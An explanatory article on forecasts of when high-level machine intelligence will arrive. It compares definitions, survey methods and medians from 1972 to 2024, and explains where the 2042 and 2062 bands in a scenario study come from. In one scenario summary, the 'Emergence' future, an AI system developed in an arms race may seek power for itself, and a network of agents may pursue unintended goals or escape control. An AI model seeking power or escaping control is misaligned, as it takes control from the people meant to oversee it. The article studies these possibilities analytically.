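# When will high-level machine intelligence arrive? Forecasts and the 2042 and 2062 date ranges

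## What exactly is being forecast?

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is artificial intelligence that can do all, or nearly all, human work at least as well as people can. It overlaps heavily with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more familiar name for AI with broad human-level ability. Experts have been guessing when HLMI will arrive for half a century. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys that had asked for a date, the earliest from 1972.

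The years 2042 and 2062 are boundaries between date ranges, not predictions. They derive from *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), which described a range of possible AI futures in which HLMI arrives within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, or later. Counting from 2022 gives an early band (before 2042), a middle band (2042 to 2062) and a late band (after 2062). The late band also has to include the possibility that HLMI never arrives.

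The dates in these ranges come from surveys, forecasters and trend models. In surveys, AI researchers give their own estimates, usually once and as part of a large group. Forecasters on public platforms or standing panels give probabilities for well-specified questions and revise them as news comes in. Trend models project a measurable quantity, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, forward to the level at which the modeller expects human-level performance.

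Two such dates are comparable only if they are dates of the same event, and often they are not.

### The definitions behind the dates

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, chose the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a questionnaire that they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" because it was associated with a particular camp, and "human-level" because it tended to start arguments. They defined HLMI as machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." One expert replied that they did not know what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later regretted the vagueness of "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. These differ because a few common jobs employ a great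 many people.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept the name HLMI but defined it much more strictly. In their 2022 and 2023 surveys, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." This definition replaces "most" with "every" and "as well as" with "better", and adds a price condition. It exempts only work where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury.

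Respondents to the same surveys also forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. They put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, although the two are nearly the same event as defined.

Zhang and colleagues used a definition somewhere between the two versions of HLMI in difficulty. They asked when machines would "collectively" be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Different systems can do different tasks, and there is no cost requirement.

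Kilian and colleagues, whose scenario study uses the three bands, set a less strict test than Grace and colleagues. They asked about a system that can complete "most cognitive tasks of a human being", or "a close approximation". Placing a date from Grace and colleagues in one of the three bands therefore mixes two tests, and the stricter one should be met later.

AGI is looser still as a term. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions of AGI and its near relatives. They mostly use AGI for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. Even this review slips. Its summary describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, its chapter on definitions gives Müller and Bostrom's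 wording instead, and a later passage attaches that easier wording to results from Grace and colleagues, whose respondents never saw it. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked it.)

One of the most exact definitions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out the test that the panel used in spring 2026. AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The standard is professionals' performance in 2025, so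 it does not rise as people get better tools. Strictly, the event being forecast is that more than half of the panel *agrees* that such a system exists. A footnote to the same post describes AGI by comparison with "top human performance", which differs from the definition in the question the panellists answered.

Transformative AI differs from all of these because it is defined by its effects on the world. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects four definitions. The best known, from the philanthropic analyst Holden Karnofsky, is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The paper also notes that nobody has settled what "comparable" means here. Forecasters often substitute something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

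### One system, seven verdicts

Suppose a company starts selling a system that beats nine out of ten professionals on 95% of their tasks in every desk-based occupation, from tax law to software engineering. It costs three times as much as the people it could replace, and it cannot wire a house, operate on a patient or reliably fold laundry. Has high-level machine intelligence arrived?

| Definition | Work it covers | Human standard | Cost condition | Does the office system pass? |
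|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Typical human | None | Unclear; depends on how one counts "most" |
| HLMI, Kilian and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | A human being | None | Yes |
| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid to do the task | None | Almost certainly not; too much paid work is physical |
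| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | No |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | No |
| AGI, LEAP panel | 90% of non-physical tasks in each desk-based occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human cost | Yes, once most of the panel agrees |
| Transformative AI | Any | None; the test is the effect on society | None | Unclear until the effects show |

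The definitions differ mainly on physical work. A forecaster who expects rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics could consistently date LEAP's AGI to the 2030s and Grace and colleagues' HLMI to the 2060s, putting the first in the early band and the second possibly in the late one. Price also matters, though less. A system that could do every job, including the physical ones, but cost three times a human wage would meet Zhang and colleagues' definition but not Grace and colleagues'.

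### Feasible, on sale, in use

Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." For a set of narrower tasks in the same survey, they defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not it ever does. A forecast of feasibility can therefore come true without anyone losing a job. LEAP's definition of AGI also requires the system to be on the market, but doesn't require anyone to buy it.

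Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Then products and workplaces adopt it. Finally, its effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists usually forecast its effects, so someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

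It is unclear how long the gaps will last. Productivity gains from electricity came to American manufacturing two to four decades after it was first adopted. Sarma and colleagues point out that software spreads almost instantly and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory around a new source of power, which is what took decades. But capable AI, unlike electricity, might also help with its own deployment.

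Respondents may misread even a carefully worded question. In the preprint of their survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suspected that some people took "full automation of labour" to require that employers adopt the machines, although the question's wording ruled out that reading.

The forecasts also depend on a condition that people often omit when quoting the results. Müller and Bostrom, and Grace and colleagues in their HLMI question, asked people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The forecasts therefore exclude a great war or an economic collapse, and arguably a long legal ban on AI research. A planner who thinks such events are possible should put the chance of arrival by any given year somewhat below the published one.

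### How to read a forecast

A forecast of this sort is a curve showing, for each year, the chance that the event has happened by then (the cumulative probability). The curve can rise or stay flat but cannot fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Zhang and colleagues discarded 12 sets of answers that broke this rule. The median year is the year in which the curve reaches 50%.

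Suppose a forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Its median year is 2050, which means that HLMI is as likely to arrive by 2050 as it is to arrive later or not at all. It does not mean that HLMI will arrive in 2050 itself. If the probability grows evenly between the stated points, each year from 2030 to 2050 adds two percentage points, so the chance of arrival in that particular year is about 2%.

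The median also doesn't have to be the single most likely year. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI that speeds up its own development, shows the difference. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept the story centred on 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Journalists later treated the year in the title as a confident prediction. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it could not confidently predict any specific year.

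Surveys also use "median" to mean the middle answer among many people. Müller and Bostrom's respondents each named a year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving, and the median of those years was 2040. The mean was 2081, because the form accepted years up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the average.

The three bands take a little arithmetic. Again letting the probability grow evenly between the stated points, the invented forecast reaches 34% by 2042 and about 57% by 2062:

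| Arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Early band, before 2042 | 34% |
| Middle band, 2042 to 2062 | 23% |
| Late band, after 2062 but by 2100 | 23% |
| Late band, after 2100 or never | 20% |

The median year, 2050, falls in the middle band, but that band is the least likely of the three, and the late band has 43% in total. A forecast's median alone doesn't show which band the forecaster considers most likely.

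Three points also don't determine the shares. Someone who expects almost nothing between 2030 and 2045 and then a rush of progress could give the same three numbers while putting little more than 10% in the early band. The three points guarantee only that the chance by 2042 is between 10% and 50%.

The possibility that HLMI never arrives, in the last row of the table, is the easiest to overlook. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never", and 28 of 170 did so when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing, but the averages exclude those answers. Zhang and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a type of curve that always rises to 100% eventually, and they warned that such a curve cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

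LEAP asks how likely AGI is before 2100 and, separately, in what year it will arrive if it does. This keeps the doubt about whether AGI will arrive by then visible, but it changes what the median means. In the invented forecast, HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. The median is 2050 if the other 20% of cases are counted, and 2045 if they are left out, because the curve reaches 40%, half of 80%, in that year. The years LEAP publishes for AGI leave those cases out.

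## Where do the years 2042 and 2062 come from?

Kilian and colleagues calculated the years 2042 and 2062 when they wrote up their survey results. They had given respondents three options for the arrival of HLMI, expressed as a number of years away, and they added those numbers to 2022. Respondents rated the options and did not name years, and the boundaries are not based on any model of AI progress.

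*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which compares published forecasts, lists medians of 2060 and 2061 from two other surveys of researchers. Their closeness to 2062 seems to be a coincidence, because those medians summarise people's answers, while 2062 is only the year where an answer option begins or ends.

Kilian and the two colleagues who co-wrote the scenario study all worked at the National Intelligence University, which educates staff of the US intelligence agencies, but the views in the paper were their own. They posted the paper in November 2022, and the journal *Futures* published it in August 2023. The last online version, from November 2023, still counts years from 2022. They studied how the risks of advanced AI might play out under different conditions, covering misuse, accidents, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and gradual damage to institutions and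 society ("structural" risks). The arrival date was only one of 14 factors, and the abstract reports no finding about it.

### General morphological analysis

Planners often build scenarios by choosing two important uncertainties and drawing a two-by-two grid, which gives four futures. General morphological analysis, developed by the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky, allows any number of uncertainties. The analyst divides a problem into dimensions, lists the conditions each could take, and treats every combination of one condition per dimension as a possible future. Three arrival ranges and four speeds of change make 12 combinations. Adding three ways the technology might spread makes 36.

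Kilian and colleagues had 14 dimensions, each with three or four conditions. Six dimensions described the technology: how capable it becomes, how fast it changes, how widely it spreads, which kind of AI leads to it, what might speed it up, and when it arrives. Three covered international competition and the main dangers, and five covered control, including safety techniques and governance. This makes 15,116,544 combinations. (They put the number of conditions at 47, but the multiplication behind that total uses four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three, which makes 46.)

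Fifteen million futures are too many to examine, so the method filters them with a cross-consistency assessment. People compare the conditions two at a time and rule out every combination containing a pair that could not occur together. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which uses the method to imagine Earth's technology in the far future, follows the usual procedure. It scores each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and keeps only the pairs that score 2 or 3. A language model supplied arguments, but people made the judgments.

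Such judgments normally come from one small group of experts meeting in person. Kilian and colleagues thought this method suited established problems with many recognised experts, but that advanced AI was too controversial for it. They used a survey instead of the group, and a calculation instead of the pair-by-pair judgments.

### Who answered, and what they rated

The survey went to universities and research groups with programmes on AI risk, technology companies with AI safety teams, and organisations concerned with existential risk. The authors also approached published AI researchers and risk analysts, and recruited through online AI alignment forums and conferences. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact.

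The survey had two questions about each condition: how likely it was to occur, and how much it would affect society and security if it did. Many experts found the impact question hard to answer with any confidence, which may explain why far fewer completed it than the likelihood question.

The respondents were not a random sample of any profession. *AI Alternative Futures*, an open call for respondents, describes the project as a graduate student's research and invites people to fill in anonymous versions of the survey that each take less than five minutes. Respondents could skip any question. In the comments below the call, the student described the survey as "rather ambiguous" and a lesson in what not to do. The final questions measured expertise to distinguish specialists from enthusiasts, but the published ratings combine everyone's answers. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong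 Western bias among respondents.

Respondents from AI safety groups and forums have thought about HLMI more than most people, and they may also be more inclined to expect it soon or to fear it. The survey can't separate these effects.

### From ratings to clusters

The next step was to average the ratings for each condition, then pair the conditions and average their scores. AGI as a level of capability, for instance, scored 51 for likelihood and 74 for impact on a scale of 0 to 100. A competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies race for rapid progress, scored 55 and 50. The pair therefore scored 53 for likelihood and 62 for impact.

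A pair's score is the average of its two conditions' scores, not the chance that both occur. Two conditions can't be more likely to occur together than the less likely one is to occur at all, yet the pair that scores 53 includes a condition that scores 51. Averaging also hides contradictions between conditions. The study defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or longer, which fits badly with HLMI arriving in under 20 years. The two together still score 37.5 for likelihood, not far below the 43.5 for early arrival with a fast takeoff.

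Kilian and colleagues had 1,120 pairs left after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. This is puzzling, because 47 conditions can form only 1,081 different pairs. The total may include three speculative items about superintelligence at the end of the survey's definitions. Adding those to the other 46 conditions gives 1,119 pairs drawn from different dimensions, one short of the reported total. If that is the explanation, the consistency check removed almost nothing except pairs within a single dimension.

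Sarma and colleagues report a common objection to detailed scenarios, that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Morphological analysis guards against this mainly through a proper consistency check, and an average of two separate ratings is a poor substitute for one.

Kilian and colleagues also looked at which conditions had ratings that rose and fell together. One group included arrival in under 20 years, a fast takeoff, an arms race and weak governance. Another included arrival after more than 40 years, international cooperation, strong governance and decentralised AI. The 20-to-40-year option was one of four conditions that linked the two groups. These patterns in survey answers may reflect real connections, such as one between an arms race and early arrival, but they are not evidence of how strong those connections are.

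Finally, the authors sorted the pairs of conditions with k-means clustering, a standard algorithm for grouping similar data points. Each point was a pair, located by its likelihood and impact scores. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the authors chose four. The algorithm places one centre per group among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The authors then matched each condition to the group where it scored highest and wrote a future for each group.

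The ratings for arrival, takeoff and diffusion (how widely advanced AI spreads when it is first developed) give a good idea of how the groups formed:

| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrival** | | |
| Under 20 years | 42 | 78 |
| 20 to 40 years | 66 | 59 |
| Over 40 years | 43 | 34 |
| **Takeoff** | | |
| Fast (minutes to days) | 45 | 88 |
| Moderate, uncontrolled | 55 | 60 |
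| Moderate, competitive | 55 | 50 |
| Slow (decades or longer) | 33 | 20 |
| **Diffusion** | | |
| Centralised (one lab or government programme) | 38 | 75 |
| Multipolar (several leading companies) | 66 | 56 |
| Decentralised (widely available) | 49 | 40 |

The algorithm grouped conditions into futures because respondents had given them similar scores, though the conditions in a future may well belong together. Early arrival, a fast takeoff and centralised diffusion all have high impact scores and likelihoods below 50, and they ended up in the same future. Late arrival, a slow takeoff and decentralised diffusion all have low impact scores and were also grouped together. The years 2042 and 2062 did not come from the algorithm, since the three arrival ranges were already among the conditions in the survey.

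### The four futures

Only one future, Balancing Act, falls in the late band. After the COVID-19 pandemic, countries turn inward and the large AI companies lose their lead. AI remains fairly limited, and cyber-attacks are the main danger. Online communities of researchers look for a different kind of AI, possibly using quantum machine learning, but advanced AI does not arrive until after about 2062. Kilian and colleagues prefer this future because it is the least disruptive.

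Accelerating Change is one of two futures in the middle band, from about 2042 to 2062. In it, technology giants centred in the West take over one industry after another and gain power at the expense of national governments. The technology changes faster than institutions can manage. The main driver is embodiment, meaning AI that learns through a real or simulated body.

In the Shadow Intelligent Networks scenario, no single system dominates. General intelligence develops from many limited AI agents communicating across networks, an idea modelled closely on Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services". The danger is that such a network pursues goals nobody intended or gets out of control. The authors thought both middle-band futures fitted the direction AI was taking in 2022.

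Emergence is the early future, in which HLMI arrives before 2042. Existing machine-learning methods improve until they can suddenly use a large amount of already available computing power (a "compute overhang"), and one system leaps ahead. The system is developed in a non-Western country during an AI arms race, inside a major company or a secret government programme, and may seek power for itself. In the survey's ratings, this future is somewhat unlikely but would have a very high impact.

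The futures therefore include much more than dates. In Emergence, existing methods are enough to reach HLMI, while in Balancing Act they are not. So evidence for early arrival is not in itself evidence for a fast takeoff or an arms race. For example, if HLMI arrived gradually in 2035, with several Western companies at about the same level, the date would fall in the early band, but the world would look more like Accelerating Change than Emergence.

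### Why the ratings are not probabilities

The likelihoods for the three arrival ranges are 42, 66 and 43, which add up to 151. These are ratings rather than probabilities, which could not total more than 100% because HLMI can arrive for the first time in only one of the ranges. Respondents judged each range on its own, so they could rate all three as fairly plausible. The likelihoods for diffusion add up to 153, and those for takeoff, which has four conditions, add up to 188.

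*AI Alternative Futures* told potential respondents that "Scenario modeling is not about prediction" and that the project did not attempt to add to existing research on forecasting AI. In their conclusion, Kilian and colleagues call forecasting specific trajectories "untenable". But their wording is inconsistent in places. One table's caption describes the rating for 20 to 40 years as "almost 70 percent probability", and a reader who saw only that caption would take it for a forecast.

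Dividing each rating by their total, 151, gives about 28% for the early band, 44% for the middle band and 28% for the late band. These percentages only illustrate the ratings and shouldn't be read as a forecast, because they depend on how the survey divided up the future. Suppose the survey had split its last option into "40 to 60 years" and "over 60 years", and each had received a rating of 43. The late band's share would then be 44% instead of 28%, even though nobody had become more doubtful about early arrival.

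Rescaling also hides disbelief that HLMI will ever arrive. The survey had no "never" option, so sceptics could express that view only by rating all three ranges as unlikely. After rescaling, someone who gave each range 10 looks the same as someone who gave each range 90, because both end up with a third of the probability in each range.

In this rough ranking, respondents found arrival in 20 to 40 years the most plausible and hardly distinguished between the other two ranges. The authors were somewhat surprised by the gap between the middle and late ranges, because they read most earlier surveys as pointing to 40 years or more. They took the difference as a sign that expectations were rising, and cited several AI systems released in 2022 as a likely reason. But the survey had 79 respondents, recruited partly through AI safety forums, so the difference could equally come from who answered.

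Respondents expected HLMI to affect society and security far more if it arrived early. Their impact ratings fall steadily from 78 for arrival in under 20 years to 34 for arrival after more than 40. These ratings don't indicate when respondents expected HLMI to arrive.

### Before 2040 or before 2042?

The ranges themselves are less exact than "2042" and "2062" suggest. In the appendix, where they define each survey condition, Kilian and colleagues give different dates from the ones in their scenarios:

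| Band | Label in the results | Years in the scenarios | Label in the appendix | Years in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Under 20 years | Before 2042 | Less than 20 years | Before 2040 |
| Middle | 20 to 40 years | About 2042 to 2062 | 20 to 50 years | 2035 to 2070 |
| Late | Over 40 years | After about 2062 | Greater than 50 years | "Before 2040" |

The last entry repeats the early band's definition word for word. This must be a mistake, since HLMI cannot be more than 50 years away and also arrive before 2040. *Definitions for Conditions*, an earlier sheet of definitions for the survey, has the same dates, "20 to 50 years" label and mistake, so the error probably came from there.

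The early and middle bands in the appendix also overlap, so someone who expected HLMI in 2037 could choose either. Someone who expected it in 2066 would choose the middle band under the appendix's definitions but the late band under the scenarios. It isn't clear which wording each respondent relied on, because the survey had several versions and the longer definitions were in a separate document.

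The appendix's range, 2035 to 2070, covers 35 years, while 2042 to 2062 covers only 20. HLMI is more likely to arrive within a longer range, so people who had the appendix's dates in mind had good reason to rate the middle option higher. The longer range may explain part of that option's lead over the other two.

The first boundary could reasonably lie anywhere from 2035 to 2042, and the second anywhere from 2062 to 2072 (50 years after the survey). Forecasts of 2041 and 2043 fall in different bands, but nothing in the study makes that difference meaningful. The two years work well enough for sorting other people's forecasts, provided that nobody treats them as findings. They also have to stay fixed, because the meaning of "under 20 years" changes over time. In 2022 it meant before 2042, but at the end of 2026 it means before the end of 2046.

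### Later use of the bands

Later research appears to have made little use of these date ranges. Koessler and Schuett (2023) cite the study for its method in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries. They describe it as an application of cross-impact analysis, in which experts assess how events are related to one another. This is generous, because the survey's respondents rated conditions one at a time and the researchers calculated the relationships afterwards. Kilian (2024) took up the study's theme of structural risk in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*.

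More recent scenarios tend to have much shorter horizons. Sarma and colleagues single out two influential ones, *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which argues that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2030. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also stops at the end of this decade. Scenarios like these fall entirely within the early band, so boundaries at 2042 and 2062 cannot separate them from one another.

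## What have surveys of AI researchers found?

In the latest large survey, AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The early band also ends in 2042, but this is a coincidence. AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, California, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

The survey is the fourth in a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016. The surveys ask nearly identical questions and use the same strict definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives the four median years as 2061 (in the 2016 survey), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023) and 2042 (2024). In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The date for full automation of labour (FAOL) also became earlier, moving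 from 2116 in the 2023 survey to 2098, but it is still 56 years later than the date for HLMI.

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the companies that build the most advanced models are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. According to Portfolio, the heads of the leading labs expect much faster progress than the typical expert. If their staff agree with them, a sample that included more of those staff would have given an earlier date. The answers are also two years old, so they don't reflect AI developments in 2025 or 2026.

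Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years, though 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is a much easier test than HLMI because it doesn't include physical work or a price condition, so the results of this small poll don't extend AI Impacts' series.

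### From 1972 to 2013

Müller and Bostrom collected the results of several older polls, which varied more with who was asked than with when they were asked. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. The most common of the answers he plotted was more than 50 years, or after 2022. In 2006, at a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth meeting that launched the field, 123 participants voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen.

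Three years later, in 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave a 50% chance that AI would do Nobel-level research by 2045. At a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, 35 participants gave a median estimate of 2050 for human-level AI. The change between 2006 and 2009 probably reflects who was surveyed, since people who attend a conference on AGI mostly think that AGI is achievable, and the whole field is unlikely to have changed its mind in three years.

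Müller and Bostrom's own survey of 2012 and 2013 had the same difficulty. They combined four groups, with very different response rates:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
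| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median matches the AGI group's, although the other three groups all had medians of 2048 or later. AGI researchers supplied 42% of the replies. They also knew who was surveying them, since Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences where they recruited the first two groups.

### Settling near 2060

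*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey in the AI Impacts series. It was sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, rather than to selected groups as before. Of these 1,634 researchers, 352 (21%) replied. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. Most respondents (82%) worked in universities.

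In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017) objected that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were leading experts, and that AGI researchers might be predisposed to early dates. To get a better sample, he surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The AI authors' median was 2061 and the robotics specialists' was 2065. Walsh gives no response rates, and he kept sending questionnaires to the robotics group until he had at least 100 replies.

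The presence of AGI enthusiasts in Müller and Bostrom's survey explains only part of the difference between its results and Walsh's. Even the most-cited authors in that survey said 2050, 11 years earlier than the date Walsh's AI authors gave for the same definition.

Walsh's third group was 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. Their median forecast was 2039, more than two decades before the experts', and he concluded that the public expected HLMI too soon. But these readers found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players, and they chose to take part, so they may have been more impressed by AI than the public as a whole.

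Walsh's years are also less exact than they look. Respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never", and Walsh calculated 2061 by interpolating between 2050 and 2075. The experts' years for a 90% chance, 2109 and 2118, depend on how he treated "after 2100".

Walsh also describes a poll by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who in March 2016 asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when "superintelligence" would arrive. The poll defined this as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. More than nine in ten respondents expected it after 2041 or not at all, though superintelligence is a higher bar than any definition of HLMI.

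In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two machine-learning conferences as in 2016. They received 524 responses (20%) and used 296, mostly because the others had skipped the forecasting questions. The result was 2060. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in summer 2022, with 738 respondents, and again got 2060. (It first published the figure as 2059, and later changes to the code and data cleaning moved it by a year.)

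From 2016 to 2022, every large survey that asked researchers for a year had a median between 2060 and 2065. Grace and colleagues used a much stricter definition than Walsh, but they described his question as almost identical to theirs and saw the closeness of the two results as a sign that theirs was robust. They say in their own appendix that easier definitions should produce earlier dates. AI Impacts also warned in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition, which limits comparison.

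Walsh's date was no earlier than the others, though it should have been clearly the earliest if respondents had paid close attention to the definitions. A plausible explanation is that many people answered a vaguer question, such as "when will AI be as good as us?", regardless of the wording. If so, respondents did agree on 2060, but as the date of a loosely defined event.

### Two more appearances of 2062

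The year 2062 also turns up twice in these surveys, with no connection to Kilian and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered in 2016 to ask them again, using the original definition. Of these, 84 replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016, those 49 people had collectively given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062. Three years later, they gave 2076. The group is too small for the change to be statistically significant.

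The 49 were also not typical of the original respondents. Only 14% of the people who answered again had earned their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. This may be why the 49 gave a later date in 2016 than the whole group did. Zhang and colleagues calculated 2058 for the whole group, while Grace and colleagues had published both 2061 and 2057 from the same answers, depending on the calculation. Because the date varies this much with the method, 2062 is no more meaningful than the years around it.

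*2062* is also the title of a popular book by Walsh. The year probably comes from his survey, in which the medians for the two expert groups were 2061 and 2065. The average of those medians, weighted by group size, is 2062.

### The 13-year drop

AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023, and the median forecast fell from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

Sampling does not seem to explain the change. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. Among the half of respondents who named years rather than probabilities, the drop was statistically significant (p = 0.0001). The forecast date for FAOL also moved 48 years earlier.

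A survey about the future of AI could also attract mainly people who are excited or worried about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against this, including an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and a payment of about $50 to each respondent. The project contacted around 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest. Enthusiasts may still have replied more often than others, but that could have produced a drop of this size only if the difference in reply rates was much larger in 2023 than in 2022.

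The more likely cause is what happened in AI between the two surveys, a period AI Impacts called an "eventful fourteen months". The 2022 respondents answered between June and early August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By the second survey, in October 2023, researchers had also seen GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Two widely publicised open letters had warned about the dangers of AI, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union had begun to consider regulation.

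The survey cannot separate the effect of better technology from the effect of the attention. Forecasts for specific skills hardly moved, though they should have moved a good deal if researchers had simply noticed that machines were learning those skills faster. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Grace and colleagues had also asked respondents whether their own area had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share who said the second half rose only from 56% to 60%.

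In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found almost the opposite. Researchers expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey, but their forecast for HLMI had not changed. Forecasts for HLMI evidently do not follow from forecasts for particular tasks. They may depend more on researchers' general impression of AI progress, which ChatGPT could have changed within weeks.

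The drop is also less dramatic when measured as a change in probability. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. If the probability grows evenly between those years, the chance by 2047 was about 33%. In the forecast made a year later, it was 50%. A rise of 17 percentage points is substantial, but when the probability increases this slowly over time, even a moderate rise moves the median by many years.

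### Disagreement among researchers

In the 2016 survey, forecasts differed widely by region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, or by 2046, which is in the middle band. Those who took theirs in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years, or by 2090, well into the late band. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

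The two regions disagreed mostly about the distant future, where there is the least evidence. Respondents in both regions expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. Their forecasts differed by about ten years for surgeons and by 64 years for the automation of all jobs.

The gap persists in later surveys but may have narrowed. In 2023, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents as a group. They took part at 84% of the average rate, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date than 2047.

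Individuals differ even more than regions. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the years people gave for a 50% chance had a standard deviation of 153 years, though a few extremely late answers account for much of that. The 2023 survey had a narrower margin of error than the one before it, but Grace and colleagues point out that this came from the larger sample rather than greater agreement. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

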